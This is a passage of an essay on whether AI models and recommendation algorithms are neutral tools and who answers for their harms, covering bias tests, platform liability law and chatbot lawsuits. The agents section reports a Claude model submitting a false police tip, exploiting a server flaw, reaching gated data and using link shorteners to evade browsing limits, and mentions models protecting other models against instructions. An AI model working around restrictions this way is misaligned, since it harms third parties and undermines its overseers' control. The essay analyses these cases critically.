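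The eight forms of neutrality that Fisher and colleagues describe can't all apply at once. Two of them are answering everyone alike and mirroring each user's views. If a conservative and a liberal both ask about rent control, the first approach gives them the same answer and the second gives them opposite ones. Even stating a fact can seem to favor a position. If asked what share of a budget should go to schools, a model might avoid the question by saying that the current share is 30%, and some readers will take this as an endorsement of 30%.

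Companies mostly test for equal treatment. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded from five political angles. Its models were close to balanced on calmly worded questions, less so on emotional ones, and least balanced on strongly worded liberal ones. A month later Anthropic published a test based on paired prompts, such as requests to argue for the Democrats' and the Republicans' health policies. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it treats both requests alike. Across 1,350 pairs, two Claude models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 scored between 94% and 97%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Claude did the main grading. Newer models have since replaced all those tested.

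A paired test is a sensible way to catch a model that writes three warm paragraphs for one party and a grudging one for the other. It doesn't show what the model says when nobody mentions a party, which is how rent control is more likely to come up. Someone also has to decide which requests mirror each other. Fisher and colleagues' scheme for sorting questions struggles to place one they mention, whether human activity causes climate change. If a model writes equally confident essays for and against that claim, it passes the paired test but misleads the readers of one of them. The order's requirements to seek truth and be neutral then conflict.

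### Agents that choose their own means

Developers increasingly sell models as agents, which browse websites, run programs and fill in forms over many steps. An agent's user sets a goal and the model chooses the steps, whereas a chatbot's user reads the answer and decides what to do about it.

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police, who didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

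Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts such cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, accessed data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. According to the passage Fortune quotes, most of these cases are forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

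The pen comparison fails here in a new way, because nobody asked for a false tip and so no person using the model decided what it wrote. Defenders of the value neutrality thesis can still say that the use to judge was Anthropic staff letting a model act on its own on random websites. They may be right about who is responsible, but judging that use means asking how the model tends to behave on its own, and a pen has no such tendencies.

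People call a satnav a tool even though it picks the route, and they accept its choice because it picks among roads that drivers may use. The trouble with the agents was which means they treated as available. If an agent is trained only to finish its task, nothing in that training favours an open page over one behind a fee, just as nothing in an engagement formula favours a recipe over a rumour. The problem is that such an agent is neutral between means. According to Fortune, Anthropic's response is to modify its training so that Claude misbehaves less often. If that works, the model will favour permitted means over forbidden ones, which will make it less neutral and more useful.

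So far, people have mostly set the goals that AI models pursue. In September, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. It judged the models reckless about harm but found that they never strayed from the exercises they had been given. Such a system is still a tool in the sense that it was working on somebody's task. But Anthropic also uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model pursues a motivation of its own against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model. A system that does this is not a tool in any ordinary sense.

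### What survives of the claim

Open-weight models come closest to being a neutral tool like a pen. Anyone who downloads one can replace its system prompt, train away its refusals or, like El and Zou, train it to sell watch cases. Its maker can't later restrict those copies to subscribers. This gives users control, but it doesn't make the model neutral when they download it. In Fisher and colleagues' tests, the two open-weight models were the least restrictive but also took sides more often. DeepSeek R1 did so on 21% of questions about political opinions and Llama on 8%, while GPT-4o set out several views 99% of the time. The exact figures are doubtful because GPT-4o also labelled the responses, and it agreed with human checkers only about three-quarters of the time. The pattern is still plausible, because developers have to train a model to set out several views.

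The claim that a general-purpose model is a neutral tool holds up fairly well for narrow uses. When a model alphabetizes a list or turns a table into a chart, the input settles nearly everything, and the user can check the result. The claim is a little weaker for translation, since translating into English from a language without gendered pronouns forces any translator to make a choice. It is weaker still for a sales pitch based on a fixed product description, because the model can add details that the description doesn't mention, such as silicone. The fact that users can ask the model for anything supports the claim less as their requests leave more for the model to decide.

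Neutrality is also a reasonable aim for a designer if she says which kind she means. Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They propose a "political nutrition label" that would break down a model's leanings by subject and country and describe their sources, including the training data and the people who rated its answers. They leave open who should decide what goes on the label. If the developer decides, it will show the leanings that the developer thought to measure.

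## Who should answer for what an algorithm promotes or produces?

A company isn't responsible for its algorithm's results just because the algorithm isn't neutral. A chronological feed gives a newspaper that posts forty times a day forty times as much space as a friend who posts once, but few people would say the platform has wronged the friend. To blame a company for what its algorithm promotes, a critic must also show that the company could have foreseen the effect, that it controlled the part of the design that caused it, and that a better design was available.

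Facebook's 2018 formula shows how these premises can become true one at a time. Facebook controlled the weights throughout. When it raised the weight on comments and reshares, it could plausibly say that it expected friendlier conversations. After its own researchers found how much misinformation the reshares contained, it could foresee that more would follow, and by spring 2020 it had also tested a better design. The case for blaming Facebook is therefore much stronger in 2020 than at the start of 2018, although the formula was no more or less neutral by then.

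"Available" also has to mean available at a reasonable cost. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand said that people are careless if they skip a precaution that would cost them less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a lower weight on reshares would cost a company $2 million a year in advertising revenue and has a 1% annual chance of preventing harm worth $500 million. The expected benefit is $5 million a year, so keeping the higher weight is careless. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected benefit is only $500,000, and keeping the higher weight is not careless by this test. For a real feed, nobody knows these numbers well. The experiments on ranking and opinion found small effects, and there is no agreed dollar value for the harm of people thinking slightly worse of their political opponents.

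Nor does an algorithm's neutrality show that the company using it is not responsible. Autoplay starts the next video regardless of its content, but a company could still be careless to turn it on for nine-year-olds at midnight.

Heyndels thinks that artifacts can embody values, and that designers can be responsible for harm they didn't intend because some ignorance is culpable. He thinks that people who make new technologies for large numbers of users have a huge responsibility to assess the possible harm. So the first premise should concern what the company ought to have foreseen, not just what it did foresee. He observes that developers can use the claim of neutrality to evade responsibility, but he also warns against blaming the technology as if it were an agent, which would let them evade it too.

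### Many hands

A large organisation can cause harm even when nobody in it has done anything very wrong. Helen Nissenbaum, in "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996), calls this the problem of many hands, a phrase she took from political theory. Her main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The manufacturer had removed hardware safeguards that earlier models had, the software contained errors, the operators had got used to ignoring unexplained error messages, and the hospitals trusted the manufacturer's assurances, so each party could blame another.

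Nissenbaum thinks that several people can each be fully accountable for the same harm, and she separates accountability from the question of who should pay. For software sold to the public, she recommends strict liability, under which the producer pays for the damage even if nobody can show that it was careless. She expects this to make producers more careful.

Feeds and AI models involve at least as many hands as the Therac-25 did.

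| Decision | Who makes it for a feed | Who makes it for an AI model | Duty that could attach to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Senior managers | The developer's managers, who decide what training rewards | Say what the objective is and check what it promotes |
| Weights | Ranking engineers | Training staff, and the people who rate answers | Test changes before release and keep a dated record of them |
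| Defaults | Product managers | Whoever writes the system prompt, often another company | Protect children by default, and respect users' changes |
| Data | Engineers who choose which behaviour to record, and the users who produce it | Staff and suppliers who collect text | Look for groups that the system serves badly |
| Use | Writers, advertisers and readers | Users, and businesses that give agents tasks | Obey the law, and report harm |

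The duties in the last column don't reduce one another. Someone who makes up a rumour is fully to blame for making it up, and a company that knowingly boosts it is no less to blame for doing so. Only the shares of compensation have to add up to 100%, since a victim should be paid once.

Responsibility seems harder to assign when a system learns. Andreas Matthias argued in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004) that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. The maker of a machine that keeps learning can't predict what it will do later. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

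One reply is that people who release a machine they know to be unpredictable have chosen to take that risk. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground has a poor excuse in saying they couldn't predict which child it would bite. Sven Nyholm, in "Attributing Agency to Automated Systems" (2018), adds that people usually set the machine's goals, watch how it performs and can alter or stop it, which makes them something like the senior partner in a collaboration. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in "Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence" (2021), distinguish blame for a past harm from the duties to explain a decision to the people affected, to account to the public, and to prevent the next harm. A company that doesn't deserve blame for a surprising output might still have the other three duties.

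These replies work well for feeds. A company can't predict which rumour its ranking will promote on a given day, but it measures the ranking's overall results daily and can change a weight overnight. Matthias's argument is more plausible for a single odd action, such as the false tip that Claude submitted to the Philadelphia police. Presumably nobody at Anthropic could have predicted that particular submission, but they could have predicted that a model inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen live websites would sooner or later submit something it shouldn't.

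### Immunity for hosts

The simplest way to assign responsibility is to hold people liable for what they post and leave the host alone, which is roughly how courts have read Section 230. Writers control their own words, and a host can't check billions of posts. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc*, a New York appeals court dismissed the lawsuits over the 2022 Buffalo shooting. Lindley (2025), who wrote the majority opinion, predicted that if companies that use algorithms to sort posts were liable for every untruthful one, the internet would shrink over time to "mere message boards", as MediaPost's *Platforms Defeat Suit Over Buffalo Mass Shooting* reports.

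The main objection is that a company can satisfy all three premises and still have no legal reason to change its design. Suing the writers instead is often hopeless, because they may be anonymous, have no money or live in another country. In the Rohingya case there were also thousands of them.

The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), which summarises the free speech organisation's submission to New York's top court, takes a middle position. Platforms would keep immunity for recommendations unless they contributed materially to the illegality beyond amplifying speech. They could then be liable for design or engineering decisions that cause harm, but not for decisions inseparable from publishing. This distinction works for a broken reporting form or a speed display. It is much less clear how to apply it to the weight given to replies in ranking, which is an engineering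 decision that affects only the order in which posts appear.

### Duties to assess and reduce risk

The European Union kept its protection for neutral hosts and added duties that don't depend on any particular post. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year the serious risks their services create, including through the design of their recommender systems. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, children, public health and people's mental well-being. The companies must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, pay an outside auditor to check their compliance, and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

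The law bears on each of the three premises. A company that has written down a risk can't later claim it was unforeseeable, and it must look for better designs because it has a duty to reduce risks. Regulators can act without proving that a feed injured any particular person. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law through addictive design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how these features might harm its users, including children.

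The main objection is that terms such as "negative effects on civic discourse" are vague, so a government could pressure platforms to demote lawful political opinions in the name of reducing risk. The companies also write their own assessments and choose and pay their auditors, who may not want to lose a client. Fines go to the public budget, not to anyone the feed has hurt, although the law lets users claim compensation for losses caused by a breach.

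Some weaknesses of audits can be fixed. The public still doesn't know when most of Facebook's emergency changes of 2020 took effect. A dated log of every change to the weights, open to auditors, would prevent such gaps. Auditors could also run their own comparisons with a baseline, which outsiders now have to approximate with browser extensions and invented users. But an audit can only measure how much a ranking amplifies something, and someone else has to decide how much amplification is acceptable.

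The Act's requirement to offer a feed without profiling gives users some of the responsibility. Companies can comply while making the option inconvenient. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to offer a simpler choice and remember what users chose. User control can help someone who objects to her own feed, but it doesn't address the complaint of people like the Rohingya, who object to what other people's feeds promoted.

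### Treating a feed as a defective product

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products. In the US it lets plaintiffs' lawyers argue about a platform's features instead of its users' posts, which may get them past Section 230. In March 2026, a jury in New Mexico (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026) and another in Los Angeles accepted such arguments within two days. *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes the claims as addiction and endangerment.

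The Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, said that social media had hooked her in childhood and worsened her mental health problems. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube. Her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, while the companies' lawyers kept asking whether the evidence was really about other people's content, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The jury found that both companies were negligent and had failed to warn of the dangers. Good Morning America (2026) reports that ten jurors sided with her on every question and two sided with the companies.

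A jury awarded a woman $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages and held Meta responsible for 70%, Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports. Meta's share is $4.2 million, about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue. But thousands of similar lawsuits are waiting, and if 5,000 plaintiffs each won the same amount from Meta, it would owe $21 billion.

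The trial judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. Other cases have ended without verdicts. A Florida teenager dropped his claim against Meta in July, days before trial, after the other three companies had settled (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). In October, Meta settled with another teenager during her trial (Claims Journal, 2026, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*).

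The verdicts fit the three premises well. Companies test how long features keep people watching, they control those features, and a version without autoplay is easy to build. The features are also content neutral, so arguing that the platform treats every post alike does little to defend them.

The main objection is that causation is hard to prove. Depression has many causes, and a jury can't know how someone's childhood would have gone without Instagram. Defenders of the platforms also argue that autoplay hooks people only if the next video is interesting, so the content causes the harm. This argument has some merit, but it doesn't show that the design plays no part. Casinos design how a slot machine spins to keep people playing, even though the machine would lose its appeal if it never paid out.

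The EU has rewritten its 1985 rules on defective products. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that day to put it into national law. It counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs used over the internet. People can claim for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, without proving carelessness. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant has shown that this is likely.

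This may cover autoplay. Whether it covers feeds is less clear, because the directive's introductory text says that information is not a product and that the rules shouldn't apply to the content of digital files. Discrimination and invasion of privacy aren't grounds for a claim by themselves either. A family could therefore sue over software that kept a child awake until she became ill, but would find it much harder to sue over the content of the videos. A claim over a ranking formula would fall somewhere in between, and European courts haven't yet decided where.

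### The Buffalo lawsuits

On 14 May 2022 Payton Gendron, an 18-year-old white man, killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He later told a court that he had believed what he read online and acted out of hate. Survivors and relatives sued the owners of Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and several other services, alleging that the companies had designed these services to encourage compulsive use and promote extreme content, and had helped to radicalise Gendron.

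The trial judge let the lawsuits proceed, but Lindley's court dismissed them in July 2025. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissal by four votes to three on 23 November 2026. Caitlin Halligan joined Michael Garcia, Anthony Cannataro and Madeline Singas in the majority and also wrote separately (Roy, 2026, *Social media companies not liable for 2022 Buffalo mass shooter*).

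In a six-paragraph unsigned opinion, the majority dismissed the claims against Discord, Amazon, its streaming service Twitch and the message board 4chan under Section 230, because the complaints never specified which features of those services were addictive. For Meta, Google and Reddit, the majority didn't rely on Section 230 but held that even if everything in the complaints were true, the attack wasn't a natural and foreseeable consequence of how the companies had designed their platforms. Reuters' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026) quotes the opinion as calling the killer's actions "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain".

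In *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, Goldman (2026) points to a footnote that limits the ruling to cases in which addictive features harmed the attacker rather than the plaintiffs. He guesses that the majority added it to win Halligan's vote, and that the dissent was originally going to be the court's opinion. He says every legal question would still be open if a case like Kaley's reached the same judges.

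Halligan agreed with the dissenters that the families had properly alleged that the companies wrongfully designed addictive products. She had little doubt that a plaintiff could show a link between a platform's design and damage to young people's mental health. But Gendron had planned his attack at length, and she knew of no court that had held provocative content to be the legal cause of a violent crime. She worried that the potential liability would be enormous if plaintiffs had to show only a correlation between using social media and committing a harmful act. She also noted that the families' case depended partly on the racist posts themselves, not only on the features that delivered them.

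An example makes her worry about correlation precise. Suppose 100 million people use a ranked feed, and over ten years two of them would commit a massacre without the ranking and four do so with it. The ranking has caused two massacres, and a company with perfect data could have foreseen an increase. But nobody can tell which two of the four killers killed because of it. In a civil court, plaintiffs usually have to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. For each massacre the probability is exactly 50%, so the victims' families would lose all four cases, even though the ranking doubled the number of massacres. A rule based on total harm, such as the European duty to reduce risks, would at least address the increase.

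Jenny Rivera dissented, joined by Chief Judge Rowan Wilson and Shirley Troutman. Peltz reports that they noted Gendron had described himself in his diary as an online "addict" whose mental health had "seriously degraded". They thought a jury should have decided whether mass shootings had become common enough to put the companies on notice that their products could contribute to one. A lawyer for some of the families also complained that juries usually decide foreseeability.

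The dissenters have the better argument about procedure. Whether a company could have foreseen a harm depends on what it knew, and plaintiffs mostly learn that from internal documents, which they can usually demand only if the case goes ahead. The public knows what Facebook's staff thought of the 2018 formula because someone leaked their memos. The majority may still have been right that the lawsuits would have failed, since a jury would have had to trace a carefully planned massacre to a ranking formula rather than to the people who wrote the propaganda.

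Although the court dismissed the lawsuits, four of its seven judges doubted that Section 230 covers all claims of this kind. They didn't form a majority for any rule. The court had said in 2011 that the law protects traditional editorial functions, but Halligan thought this did little to settle whether what modern platforms do counts as one. The three dissenters went further and said that the law doesn't protect a company that designs a defective product and fails to warn people about it. The appeal also raised the question of whether social media platforms are products, according to the New York Court of Appeals' *Case Issue Statements* (2026), but the majority didn't need to answer it to dismiss the lawsuits.

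### Chatbots and agents

Claims against chatbot makers avoid two of the difficulties in the Buffalo lawsuits, because the injured person is often the user and no third party wrote the words. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and she wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

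In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had also killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI answered that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold others responsible for a suicide, because the person's own decision comes between the others' conduct and the death. But foreseeability is easier to argue here than in Buffalo, because a user may tell a chatbot in plain words what they are thinking of doing, while a feed records only that someone watched a video to the end.

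The third premise can still defeat a claim. ChatGPT once told a journalist, falsely, that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had suffered no loss and the journalist soon realised that the accusation was false. The judge also found that Walters hadn't shown what a reasonably careful company would have done differently, given that OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them. If making any model that sometimes invents facts counts as careless, every developer is careless. A legislature could still decide that developers should pay even when they aren't at fault, which would be strict liability.

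An AI agent may harm someone who has never used it. Suppose a travel agency tells an agent to find the lowest hotel prices, and the agent breaks into a hotel's booking system to get them. The agency did not intend the break-in, and the developer had never heard of the hotel. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. If it became law, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

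In effect, the draft would close Matthias's gap by law. The hotel wouldn't have to find out which of the many parties involved was at fault, and the developer would have a reason to train its models to stop when they are denied access. Developers are also better placed than travel agencies to test for such behaviour. But they don't control everything. The agency might have given the agent passwords it shouldn't have had, or told it never to give up. If the model is open-weight, someone else may have trained it to be less cautious. A rule that ignored this would encourage developers to sell only to large customers they could supervise. A fair version would let the developer recover some of the money from whoever made the system more dangerous.

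The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw it. Europeans injured by an AI system therefore rely on the new product rules and on each country's ordinary negligence law. This could be awkward for the hotel, because the product rules protect individuals, not companies.

### Would liability remove lawful speech?

The most serious objection to holding companies liable for what they promote is that they will protect themselves by removing or hiding lawful posts. Suppose a company earns one cent from each post accusing a business of fraud, and one such post in 10,000 leads to a lawsuit that costs $50,000. Each post then costs the company an average of $5. If it can't tell which accusation will lead to a lawsuit, it will remove all 10,000, including the true ones. Readers might gain a great deal from learning which businesses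 commit fraud, but the company doesn't receive that benefit.

The US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made booksellers criminally liable for obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them, and the court struck the rule down because booksellers would stock only what they had inspected. Similarly, after Congress removed part of Section 230's protection for content connected with prostitution and sex trafficking in 2018, Craigslist closed its whole personal ads section, though most of the ads had presumably been legal.

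Making companies liable only for posts they know about is less drastic, but people can abuse reports. A builder can report a customer's truthful complaint as defamatory, and the company's safest response is to delete it. The evidence on how much companies delete legitimate posts this way is mixed. From 2018, Germany threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million for systematically failing to remove plainly illegal posts that users reported. In the first half of that year, YouTube removed about 27% of the items reported under the law and Twitter about 11%, so they weren't deleting everything people reported. But these figures leave out posts the companies removed under their own rules, which they could have tightened to avoid the law.

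Even a company that wins a lawsuit has to pay to defend itself. In *Section 230*, a collection of posts on the site Techdirt, Masnick and Beadon say that the law's real benefit was to get bad cases dismissed as early as possible. They therefore regard the Ninth Circuit's August ruling, that Section 230 doesn't spare a company from trial, as a huge loss. A large company can afford a five-week trial like the one in Los Angeles, but a hobbyist who runs a gardening forum can't, and may shut it down after the first letter from a lawyer.

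The objection is strongest against liability for particular posts and much weaker against duties about features. A company that must switch off autoplay for children has no reason to delete anyone's opinion. Duties about ranking formulas fall in between. If a company fears being sued over hateful posts, it may demote every post about immigration, and people who write calmly about immigration will lose readers too.

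The Digital Services Act offers these writers some protection. A platform that removes or demotes a post for being illegal or against its rules must normally tell the author why, and the author can complain. But a cautious company can also make replies count for less in how it ranks everyone's posts. Posts that start arguments, including arguments worth having, will then reach fewer people, and the company doesn't have to notify anyone because it hasn't acted against any particular post.
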